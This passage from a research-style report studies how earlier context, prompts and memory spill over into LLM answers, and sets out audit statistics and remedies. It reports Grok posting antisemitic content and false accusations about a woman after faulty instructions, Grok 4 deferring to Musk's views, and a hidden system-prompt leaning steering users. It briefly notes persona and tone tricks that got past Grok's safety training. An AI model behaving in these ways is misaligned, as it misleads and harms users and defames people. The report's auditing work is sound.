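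xAI blamed a different set of instructions. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, describes an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions to the bot on X. They stayed in force for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. The television station KEYT, carrying a CNN report, gives the lines that xAI considered responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response".

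Both sets of instructions were active when the posts appeared, so the posts alone can't show which set caused them. The timing gives xAI's account some support, because the public line about politically incorrect claims had been in place since the weekend. The Decoder reports that xAI removed such permissions from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but that the prompt of Grok 4, a new model released the same week, allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. These changes therefore don't settle the question, and xAI didn't publish a comparison of Grok's answers with and without each line.

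The lines that xAI blamed don't mention Jews, Hitler or any policy. They mostly concern tone, so some of the political content probably came from the posts Grok was answering. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 79.8% of requests were replies within existing threads, so an instruction to match the tone of a post usually gave Grok someone else's words to match. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which collects 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok, reports that users could get past Grok's safety training by asking it to adopt a persona or mirror a tone. The restored instructions told Grok to do something similar in every thread. But Engadget reports that some of the references to Nazis were unprompted, so imitation isn't the whole explanation.

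In one thread, Grok made false claims about a woman in a video screenshot. It said she owned a particular X account, called her a "radical leftist" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas. NPR traced what appears to be the same video to 2021, four years before the floods (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, Michigan Public, 2025).

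Who appears in a picture doesn't depend on anyone's politics, so this post is closer to the résumé case than most of the others. But the name apparently came from a troll account that had posted about the floods. Grok might have made the same mistake with its usual prompt and only described the woman less viciously. Running the same thread again without the restored lines would have shown whether they affected the identification or only the description.

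The published prompts don't settle the cause either. After the May incident, xAI promised to make Grok's system prompts public, and the company, now called SpaceXAI, still maintains a public collection of them. But by xAI's account, the old instructions reached the bot through an update to other code, so the published prompt may not have included all of Grok's instructions. An outsider relying on it could have blamed the line about politically incorrect claims without knowing that other instructions were active.

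### Politics that arrived through web searches

Soon afterwards, Grok 4 answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. According to an xAI statement quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, Grok 4 had searched the web and found jokes about the July posts. The faulty instructions were gone by then, but the text they had helped to produce was still online, and a search brought it into the context of a question that had nothing to do with politics.

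Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". No instruction to do this has been published. The Decoder reports that Grok 4 consulted Musk's views on controversial subjects but not when asked about the best type of mango. This influence was therefore limited to politics, unlike the one in May.

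xAI responded by adding instructions. One required answers to come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A deployed Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also tells the model to reject inappropriate earlier posts by Grok if they appear in search results.

*Don't Change My View*, a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, used that prompt as its neutral baseline. The prompt is neutral only in that Grok normally runs with it. It includes a political instruction, which lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question. An experiment that starts from this prompt therefore measures a change from xAI's usual settings, not from a prompt without political instructions.

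### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

A much subtler effect appeared in ChatGPT. Researchers could find it only by asking the same questions with and without the user's stored information. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a team at Princeton University recruited 160 users in five US states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, a browser extension sent political questions through each user's own account, asking every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers were personalised.

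The repeated runs matter because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 can be an effect of memory. The audit found an excess of 0.12 standard deviations.

The researchers describe this as more partisan slant in personalised answers, but the figure would also rise if memory made the answers more variable without moving them towards either party. A separate measure of direction gives better evidence of slant. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The statistical evidence for this shift is weaker (p < 0.05) than for the excess difference (p < 0.001), and the researchers call their analysis preliminary.

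A shift this small would be very hard to see in a single answer. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. They think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise.

The shift may be larger than average for participants who often discuss politics with ChatGPT, since its memory may contain a lot about their politics and nothing about the politics of others. But memory also contains facts about jobs, families and places, which could move an answer in the same direction without ChatGPT using the person's politics. Some of the change may be welcome, since people who ask whom to vote for may want an answer that takes account of who they are. All the questions were political, so the audit doesn't show whether the same memories would affect a résumé score.

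### Which failures people notice

People noticed the prompt change in May because the replies were absurd. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compares it with a change in February 2025, when Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. That instruction affected answers on its own subject. A user who asked about misinformation would have received an ordinary-looking answer with some sources missing.

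A small change in verdicts would be even harder to notice. In Civelli and colleagues' moderation experiment, personas from opposite corners of the political compass differed by about five flagged posts in a hundred, a difference nobody could detect by reading individual decisions. Most Grok users would also have had little to compare its answer with, since 76.8% of those in Bobek and colleagues' sample tagged it only once.

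People may also act on a hidden slant. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) discusses an experiment by Anthropic in which experts worked with an AI agent whose system prompt gave it a secret leaning. The experts' decisions followed that leaning 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. This suggests that users can't be relied on to correct a slant, though it doesn't prove that the experts failed to notice it. Lasser describes the task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, so people might be more alert when the subject is political.

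Before-and-after tests can reveal changes that users don't report. The New York Times asked Grok the same political questions after successive prompt updates in 2025. According to The Decoder, by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, while its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The instructions were meant to change political answers, so the test measured how well they worked, not whether they affected anything else. Adding unrelated tasks, such as scoring résumés, would have measured both.

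Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people can compare them within hours, whereas most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are private. Grok's prominence in this record therefore doesn't show that it is more prone to spillover than other chatbots. If a prompt change made ChatGPT or Claude bring up immigration when answering accounting questions, it would probably still become known because users would share screenshots, but a change that took three points off some applicants' scores probably wouldn't be discovered.

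## How to detect contamination across tasks

An audit that has the model judge the same résumés after different texts can find a change too small to notice in any single score. The audit needs care, because it can easily miss a small effect or find one that doesn't exist.

### A warning from research on people

Psychologists once reported a similar effect in people. *A single exposure to the American flag shifts support toward republicanism* (2011), by Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin, describes an online experiment during the 2008 US presidential election. People who briefly saw an American flag moved towards the Republicans in their beliefs and voting, and some effects lasted eight months. In a second experiment, participants guessed the time of day in four photos. Those whose photos included flags then gave more conservative answers to eight political questions.

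*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, better known as the Many Labs project, repeated the photo experiment and tests of 12 other psychological effects with 6,344 participants across 36 samples. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, but the flag effect didn't. Its average size was close to zero, and the only sample with a significant difference showed it in the opposite direction from the original result. The original researchers had suggested that the effect might depend on how strongly people identify as American, or on whether they think of the typical American as a Republican, but neither explained the failure. The project didn't repeat the eight-month follow-up.

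In *Has the effect of the American flag on political attitudes declined*, Carter, Pandey and colleagues (2020) then pooled all the studies from the original laboratories, with 9,656 participants. They found an effect in the early data that later shrank to roughly zero. They think the flag's influence may really have declined, but that it is also plausible that the early results were false positives.

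The flag effect had a plausible explanation and significant results in two experiments, and some claims about language models have less support than that. Unlike a person, a model receives its earlier essay as part of its input, so the essay will almost always change the probabilities of the next answer slightly. The open question is whether the change is large enough to matter. Researchers can rerun a model thousands of times at low cost, so they have little reason to rely on a small sample.

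### Setting up the runs

An audit of the résumé case could follow these steps:

1. Before running anything, write down the items, the prompts, the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Choose tasks at all four distances from the stance, from the same issue to a task with no political content.
3. Write several pairs of left-wing and right-wing texts that match in length and form, with a neutral text to go with each pair.
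4. Have the model judge every item after a left text, a right text, a neutral text and no text, using a new conversation each time.
5. Confirm that the stance took hold.
6. Repeat the runs without changing anything, to measure how often verdicts flip at random.
7. Use mostly borderline items, with some clear ones for comparison.
8. Report the direction of any shift as well as its size, and count missing or unclear answers separately.

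Researchers need several texts per side because two essays can differ in tone and quality as well as politics. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, two conservative texts had very different effects on GPT-5, so a result from one essay is weak evidence about conservative essays in general.

The new conversations keep one verdict from influencing the next, as happened in Temkit's experiment. Mixing the left and right texts on the same server also keeps differences between servers from being mistaken for an effect of the political stance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that results from the same unmodified model varied by up to about three percentage points between server instances.

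Kaplan's method is the closest published template for such an audit, although it concerns *fine-tuning* (further training on new examples) rather than political stances. Kaplan trained two small models on partly harmful medical advice, then tested whether they had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. The statistical problem is the same as with résumés, because the researcher has to decide whether answers to identical questions really differ between two conditions.

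To check whether the model adopted the essay's stance, the auditor can ask it about the essay's issue, such as whether immigration should fall. The auditor should ask this in a copy of the conversation, because asking in the original would add another political turn before the résumé. If the model gives the same answer after the left and right essays, unchanged résumé scores are little evidence of how a model that has adopted a stance would judge résumés. They would still reassure an employer who only wants to know whether writing such essays does any harm.

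The audit also needs a *positive control*, a test of whether it can detect a real change. Kaplan used training sets in which a known share of the advice was harmful. For résumés, an auditor could remove one required qualification from each and check that the acceptance rate falls. Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) used as controls two methods of running a model faster that were known to damage its answers. The measurements ranked the two methods correctly, but the damage was about twice as large as predicted. A positive control can therefore show that an audit works without showing that its figures will hold in another setting.

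Kaplan's results also give a reason to test a model with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. With reasoning on, one model gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest 1.2 percentage points less often after training in which 75% of the advice was harmful than after harmless training, a difference too small to detect reliably. With reasoning off, the difference was 30 points. In Pihulski and Kocoń's moderation experiment, reasoning seemed to have the opposite effect, making political personas more distinct. An auditor therefore can't predict which setting will show more spillover.

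Another of Kaplan's tests put the harmful advice in the conversation instead of the training data. The model read 100 earlier medical exchanges, written as if it had given the answers itself. With reasoning on, its answers about self-interest differed little or not at all between harmful and correct exchanges, and the test could reliably detect a difference of 2.5 points. This is mildly encouraging evidence that earlier turns have little effect on unrelated answers, but the test used one small model and did not involve politics.

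### Finding borderline résumés

A stance is most likely to change verdicts that could go either way, so most runs on a random sample of applicants would be uninformative. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, describe a way to write suitable résumés. They collected 186 job descriptions and divided each into required and preferred qualifications. A language model then wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications, a weaker version missing some of them, and a stronger version that added some of the preferred ones. To make two equally qualified applicants, they had the basic résumé reworded and added different irrelevant details to each copy.

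The equally qualified pairs are borderline cases, since nothing relevant favours either applicant. The unequal pairs show how much a real difference in qualifications changes the verdict, which can be compared with the effect of a stance. Machine-written résumés need checking, though. Castleman and colleagues reviewed 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors.

An auditor can also find borderline cases among real résumés by running each one ten times with no earlier text and keeping those that the model accepts three to seven times. The no-text condition in the audit then needs fresh runs, because some résumés will have fallen in that range by luck, and the model's decisions on them will look more consistent the next time, whatever text comes first. Kaplan chose two traits because they had shifted most in a preliminary test, and took a similar precaution by retesting them with newly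 written questions. The shift in one trait fell from about 18 points to 12.

A sample of only borderline applicants exaggerates the average effect across all applicants. If a tenth of applicants are borderline and the stance affects nobody else, a four-point difference in the sample means a 0.4-point difference across the whole pool. The audit should report both figures.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model judges 500 borderline résumés after a left-wing essay and the same 500 after a right-wing one.

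| | Accepted after the right essay | Rejected after the right essay |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after the left essay | 201 | 48 |
| Rejected after the left essay | 27 | 224 |

The model accepts 249 applicants (49.8%) after the left essay and 228 (45.6%) after the right one, a difference of 4.2 percentage points.

*McNemar's test* is a standard way to check whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores the 425 résumés with the same verdict both times and uses only the 75 that changed. If the politics of the essay made no difference, each of those would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 37.5 each way. With b résumés accepted only after the left essay and c only after the right, the test statistic is

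(b − c)² / (b + c) = (48 − 27)² / 75 = 441/75 = 5.88

A value this large has a p-value of about 0.015, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.8 to 7.6 points, so the effect is probably real but could be trivial or serious.

Some software applies a correction that makes the test stricter, here giving 400/75 = 5.33 and a p-value of about 0.021. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the corrected version has considerably less power to detect real differences than the uncorrected one. The auditor should choose a version in advance, since a borderline result might be significant under only one of them.

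Next, the auditor repeats the left-essay run unchanged. Suppose 60 verdicts flip, with 31 résumés accepted only the first time and 29 only the second. The statistic is 4/60, or 0.07, which is no evidence of a difference, as expected for identical runs. But 12% of the verdicts flipped with the same essay, compared with 15% when the politics changed.

Reporting that "politics changed 15% of hiring decisions" would be misleading, because most of those changes would have happened anyway. Even the rise from 60 changes to 75 could be chance. The evidence for an effect is that the 75 changes went mostly one way, while the 60 split almost evenly. Kaplan ran the same kind of check on 40 versions of the two models. Identical runs typically differed by about three percentage points, and only two of the 40 differences were statistically significant, the number expected by chance.

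The neutral run shows how much each essay changed the verdicts. If the model accepts 245 applicants (49.0%) after the neutral text, the right-wing essay lowered acceptance by 3.4 percentage points and the left-wing essay raised it by 0.8. The right-wing essay would then account for most of the 4.2-point difference between the two.

McNemar's test can also miss an effect when changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 résumés had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero, even though 120 changed verdicts would be twice the number in identical runs. This could happen if a stance helped some kinds of applicant and hurt others. An auditor should therefore also compare the total number of changes with the number in identical runs, and test groups of applicants separately if there is a reason to expect opposite effects.

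If the model judges each résumé after several pairs of essays, the results for one résumé aren't independent, and treating them as separate cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Kaplan had the same problem with six wordings of each question and solved it by *resampling*, which means drawing whole questions at random, with repeats, thousands of times and recalculating the difference each time. The spread of those differences shows the uncertainty. An auditor can resample whole résumés in the same way, even when the judgments are scores from 0 to 100, which McNemar's test can't handle. The auditor should also check that the shift appears with most pairs of essays, not just one.

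### Why a small study that finds nothing proves little

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For McNemar's test it depends on the difference d and on D, the share of items whose verdict changes. The number of items needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

Researchers use this formula in many fields. For example, *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used it to plan a comparison of two ways to screen cancer patients for malnutrition. For a two-point difference at the same 15% rate of disagreement as in the example, it gives

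n = (1.96√0.15 + 0.84√(0.15 − 0.02²))² / 0.02² ≈ 2,940

An audit with 500 résumés would detect a true two-point difference only about 21% of the time, even though a difference of that size would change the outcome for a net 200 of 10,000 borderline applicants. It would miss even a true difference of 4.2 points about a third of the time, so the auditor in the example was somewhat lucky.

Low power also inflates the effects that an audit does find. With 75 changed verdicts, a difference is significant only if it is at least 3.4 points. If the true difference were two points, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 70%. Small published studies can therefore make a small effect look large.

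A study that finds no effect should report how large an effect it could have missed. Suppose that another audit of 500 résumés finds 38 accepted only after the left essay and 37 only after the right. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2.6 to +3.0. In *equivalence testing*, researchers conclude that the stance makes no practical difference only if the whole interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. This audit would pass with a margin of ±5 points but fail with a margin of ±2.

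Whether two conditions count as equivalent depends on the margin chosen. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten percentage points to test whether the two versions were equally hard. McNemar's test found significant differences for four of the 12 models, but the largest was 4.8 points, so the versions counted as equivalent. That margin is reasonable for puzzles, but in hiring, a stance could change the outcome for hundreds of people in every 10,000 and still count as having no meaningful effect.

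An auditor who can't find 2,940 borderline résumés can run each one through the model more times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers to one question from the variation between questions. When two models answer the same questions, the randomness in their answers is usually larger than the variation between questions, and averaging repeated answers reduces it. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, the difference between two models had to be about 11 points to be significant if the researcher ignored which problems each had solved. Comparing them problem by problem reduced this to eight points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between two and four. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for the number of repeated answers.

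In the invented example, random flips account for 0.12 of the 0.15 rate of disagreement. Averaging ten runs per résumé after each essay would cut that 0.12 to 0.012 and leave the other 0.03 unchanged. The auditor would then need about 820 résumés to detect a two-point difference. The number of judgments would rise from 5,880 to 16,400, but an extra run usually costs less than writing and checking another résumé. Because the averages are not yes-or-no verdicts, the auditor would have to replace McNemar's test with resampling or another paired test.

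### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit of three models on four tasks produces 12 comparisons between left and right stances. If stance had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%. Publishing only the significant comparison could easily create another spurious result like the flag effect.

*Holm's correction* deals with this by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest. With 12 comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. That one and all the larger ones count as not significant. The worked example's p-value of 0.015 would fail as the smallest of 12, and narrowly fail as the smallest of four, where the limit is 0.0125.

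*TypedBench* (2026) shows that large differences usually remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It compared pairs of models on tasks such as detecting phishing messages, using McNemar's test with Holm's correction for each task. Of the 60 comparisons, 44 showed a difference of more than five points, and 43 of those remained significant. None of the nine differences below three points was significant. Spillover into a résumé score may well be that small, so an audit with many comparisons needs a larger sample. At the strictest of Holm's 12 thresholds, detecting a two-point difference would take about 5,100 résumés, compared with 2,940 without correction.

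Averaging all the tasks into one score would avoid the correction for multiple comparisons, but it could hide the effect. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven traits, two clearly moved but the overall score didn't. It is better to choose one main comparison in advance, such as résumé verdicts after left and right essays, and test it at the usual 5% level. The auditor can then correct the other comparisons as a group and treat any surprising results as hypotheses for a new audit with new résumés.

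### Why accuracy and self-reports aren't enough

Companies often check a model by measuring its accuracy, but accuracy hardly changes when new errors roughly cancel out new correct answers. This happened with the flagged posts in Civelli and colleagues' moderation experiment.

Accuracy is even less informative for résumés, because a borderline applicant often has no correct verdict. It can be measured only on the clear cases, where a stance probably has the least influence. Castleman and colleagues therefore measure *criterion validity*, how often a model chooses the better-qualified applicant, separately from *discriminant validity*, how often it declines to choose between equally qualified ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant 96% of the time, but the models they tested didn't reliably decline when the applicants were equal. Something irrelevant can decide the outcome in those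 cases, and a high accuracy score wouldn't reveal it.

Asking the model whether the essay influenced its verdict can't establish whether it did, because the model replies with the same essay in its context and has no record of what it would have answered without it. Ren and colleagues' models still shifted their choices even though they usually reported correctly that a user had no colour preference. Monitoring activations doesn't rely on the model's account, but false alarms make it a poor substitute for comparing verdicts.

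People can't reliably report such influences either. Participants in the 2011 flag study overwhelmingly believed that seeing the flag wouldn't affect them, and the researchers presented this as a sign that the influence was unconscious. The effect later failed to replicate, so the participants may have been right. Affected and unaffected respondents would both deny being influenced, so their denials are little use as evidence.

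### B-score

The study in which GPT-4o kept choosing 7 as its random number also proposes a measure of bias that doesn't require a correct answer. *B-score*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compares how often a model gives an answer in separate conversations with how often it gives the same answer when it can see its previous ones:

B(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

The researchers asked the model a question in 30 separate conversations to get P_single, then 30 times in a row in one conversation to get P_multi. They shuffled the answer options each time so that a tendency to choose the first option wouldn't count as a preference. For GPT-4o's tendency to choose 7, P_single was about 70% and P_multi was about 10%, so the B-score, which is the difference, is about 0.6. A positive score means that the model overuses an answer when its earlier answers aren't in the conversation.

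The researchers tested eight models on 36 questions about subjects such as numbers, gender and politics. The average B-score of each model's favourite answer was 0.41 on questions that called for a random choice and 0.27 on those that called for an opinion. For questions with a correct answer, the researchers scored only wrong favourites, which averaged 0.15 on hard questions and 0.06 on easy ones. The models' stated confidence was a much poorer guide to bias, because it varied mostly with the difficulty of the question and hardly differed between the answer options.

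B-score would not detect the spillover in the résumé example. In an imaginary election, GPT-4o chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump every time, both in separate conversations and in one long conversation, so its B-score was zero. The researchers interpret this as a genuine preference rather than a bias. If a political essay made a model reject an applicant just as consistently, the B-score would also be zero, even though the essay had changed the verdict. The score can also differ from zero when no stance is present, because the repeated questions are themselves earlier text.

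The measure could still help an auditor interpret an unstable baseline. If a model accepts one of two equally qualified applicants 80% of the time in separate conversations but 50% of the time in one long conversation, its original preference was probably a habit rather than a judgment about their qualifications. The auditor would have to compare runs with different stances to find out whether a stance changes that preference.

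### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations cover

Both companies have published tests of political bias, but neither test includes a later, unrelated task. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

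- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing political questions without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. This is evidence that a stance in the prompt can affect an answer, but the stance and the question are in the same message and on the same subject.

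OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The figure can't rule out spillover, because the grader is designed to detect bias in the text of a response, and a changed résumé score wouldn't look political.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic healthcare policy and one for a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses on whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. Scores for helping both sides equally well ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%. Anthropic states that the evaluation covers only single responses to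 short prompts, so it can't detect carryover to later turns.

A high score on Anthropic's test doesn't rule out spillover, because a model that writes equally good essays for both parties might still judge the next résumé differently after each one. But Anthropic has released the test's prompts, which could save an auditor much of the work of writing matched left and right texts. The auditor would have the model answer one request from a pair, give it a résumé to judge in the next turn, and then repeat the process with the other request. The auditor would still have to write neutral requests of the same form, on subjects such as beekeeping.

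## What reduces spillover

The surest way to stop an essay on immigration from affecting a later résumé score is to remove the essay from the context. Other remedies keep more of the conversation in the context, and instructions and training keep all of it. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on wrong answers, colour preferences or coding errors, and hardly any on political stances. The evidence is therefore a better guide to how the remedies rank than to how well each would work after a political essay.

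### Starting again

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared several remedies directly. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions, 500 from each of two benchmarks, after a simulated user had argued for one particular wrong answer with growing insistence. Shnaidman then applied a remedy and measured the remaining effect:

Δ = p(w | history and remedy) − p(w | no history)

On the harder benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer (w) a probability of 0.08 with no history and 0.34 after an instruction to ignore the user, a gap (Δ) of 0.26. A model counted as restored on a benchmark only if this gap almost disappeared and the model's accuracy and certainty returned close to normal.

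| Remedy | Restored, out of 14 combinations of model and benchmark |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System message warns about the earlier pressure | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Factual restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Deletion of the conversation, or of every turn with pressure | 14 |

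Deletion was almost guaranteed a perfect score, because it leaves little in the prompt beyond the question from the baseline run. Partial deletion is more informative. In five combinations with large effects, the average gap was 0.46 with the full history, 0.28 after removing the two most insistent stages of pressure, and zero only after removing all the pressure. Deleting a political essay but keeping a later exchange about it might therefore leave part of the effect.

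Starting a fresh context also removes information the user needs. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that only 36.4% of later user messages in real conversations made sense on their own, and that deleting all the history made answers considerably worse. An employer who had explained the job's requirements before pasting in the résumé would have to explain them again. That is little work for one job description but a lot for a long project.

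A model can also start the fresh context itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can't accurately simulate how they would answer without a biasing fact, but can leave that fact out and send the question to a new copy of themselves. To score a résumé, the assistant would pass on the application and the job description but not the essay. This takes extra time and computation. The original model also sometimes deliberately overrode its copy's answer in the user's favour, so the copy's score should be final. The experiments covered race, gender and agreement with users, not political stances.

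A new chat can still carry over a user's political stance if the product adds stored memories to it. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory from one part of a user's life, such as their personal beliefs, inappropriately affects an answer about another. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories by domain instead of presenting them as one list. Across seven models, their best format reduced leakage by 8.8% on average without making the memories less useful. This change is easy to make, but an employer who wants a judgment unaffected by stored memories should turn memory off.

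### Summaries and missing replies

A summary keeps some of the history, so its effect depends on what it includes. Shnaidman's neutral summary left out the user's arguments for the wrong answer, but an automatic summary might preserve the user's stance by keeping a sentence such as "the user wants the strongest case for cutting immigration". Balancing the earlier material is no substitute for removing it, since even balanced verdicts changed later ones in Temkit's experiment.

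Another option is to drop the model's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues tested this on real conversations with GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. They replaced each earlier reply with a placeholder, kept the user's messages, and had GPT-5 compare the new answers with answers based on the full history. Quality fell modestly in the main test, but the answers stayed on topic about as often. In further tests, including one where the judge saw only the user's messages, quality was often about the same as with the full history. One-sentence summaries of the replies worked better than placeholders and often led to better answers than the full history did.

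Part of the reason is that models reuse their earlier mistakes. One user asked for clustering code based on UMAP, a technique for reducing data with many variables to a few dimensions, then asked for code using a similar technique, t-SNE, instead. With its first reply in the context, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new code, which caused a bug. An AI judge found this kind of carryover in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 answers (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. The most common form was continuing an earlier task or style after the user had asked for something else. False facts, incorrect code and long-winded reasoning also carried over.

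Huang and colleagues tested whether length alone was responsible by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 errors they retested disappeared. A second run on the original history would strengthen the result, because some errors might not have recurred anyway. Still, the result suggests that the content of the replies matters much more than their length.

Dropping the model's replies would remove the immigration essay but keep the user's request for it, which names the party and the policy. It would also keep anything else in the user's messages, such as a pasted partisan article or a mention of voting for the party, and any persona in the system prompt. The method therefore suits a stance that the model developed in its own words, but nobody has tested it on a political stance.

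Software could clear the context automatically whenever the subject changes, but it would have to recognise the change. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations together and asked ten models which earlier turns still mattered. When the subject changed in a factual conversation, the correct answer was none, but Llama-3.1-8B listed at least one earlier turn 88% of the time. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 did so less than 1% of the time. In personal chats, o3's rate rose to 31%, or 18% when a phrase announced the new subject. The rates for personal chats are more relevant here because people are more likely to reveal their politics in them than in factual conversations. However, the test measured which turns a model listed, and a model might list a turn without letting it affect the answer.

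### Telling the model to ignore it

An instruction to ignore earlier text takes almost no effort to add. In Shnaidman's tests, such instructions often removed much of the effect, although the table makes them look nearly useless. In the eight combinations with figures for every stage, the request to ignore the user undid between 20% and 99% of the rise in the wrong answer's probability. The test was harsh because the user had argued repeatedly for a specific answer to the same question. An essay on immigration doesn't include a recommended score for an accountant, so a plain instruction might work better in that case.

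Instructions to disregard or avoid a bias have had mixed results in studies of other effects. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the wording of a tool's description lowered models' ratings of how aversive a task was. Telling Gemini and Grok to treat that wording as cosmetic made no significant difference. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) added a request for an unbiased answer to questions that revealed which countries models favoured. GPT-4o-mini's preferences changed by less than 2%, while Qwen2.5-72B's preference for China fell by 8.6%. The second study is political, but it concerns the models' default leanings rather than the effect of a stance given earlier in the conversation.

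A system prompt with a different persona is also unlikely to help. Fu and colleagues found that such personas mainly changed a model's starting position and had little effect on how far a user's identity or opinion then shifted it. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes congressional debates using a more detailed prompt that tells the model to acknowledge the user's topic but remove the ideological framing. The user requested that framing, so removing it doesn't test whether the prompt reduces spillover.

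### Limiting a persona to its task

Ren and colleagues tested a more specific instruction over ten turns. They gave eight models a risk-loving persona and added that "This disposition applies only to decisions that themselves involve risk or money". A second sentence gave the persona ordinary, understated preferences for everything else. At turns 1, 5 and 10, the researchers asked the models to choose between options such as a plain and an eye-catching phone wallpaper. On the turns in between, the models answered shopping questions that mentioned no trait.

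The table shows how far the persona moved these choices towards the eye-catching option, compared with a run that had no information about the person. A value of 1 is the largest possible shift.

| Model | Persona alone (turns 1, 5, 10) | With the limiting instruction (turns 1, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00, 1.00, 0.93 | 0.00, 0.00, −0.07 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.55 | −0.13, −0.15, −0.18 |
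| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.90, 0.57, 0.45 | −0.10, −0.02, −0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00, 0.87, 0.92 | 0.00, 0.20, 0.07 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.72 | 0.43, 0.12, 0.00 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 0.70, 0.62, 0.67 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.93, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.22, 0.45, 0.52 |

Without the instruction, the effect persisted through all ten turns in every model. The instruction reduced the effect in all eight models, but only the first three in the table stayed below the researchers' threshold of 0.05 throughout. None would pass if the threshold applied in both directions, because those three moved too far in the opposite direction at some point. The figures are rough because each condition had only about 60 choices per measurement, so a difference of three choices is enough to reach the threshold.

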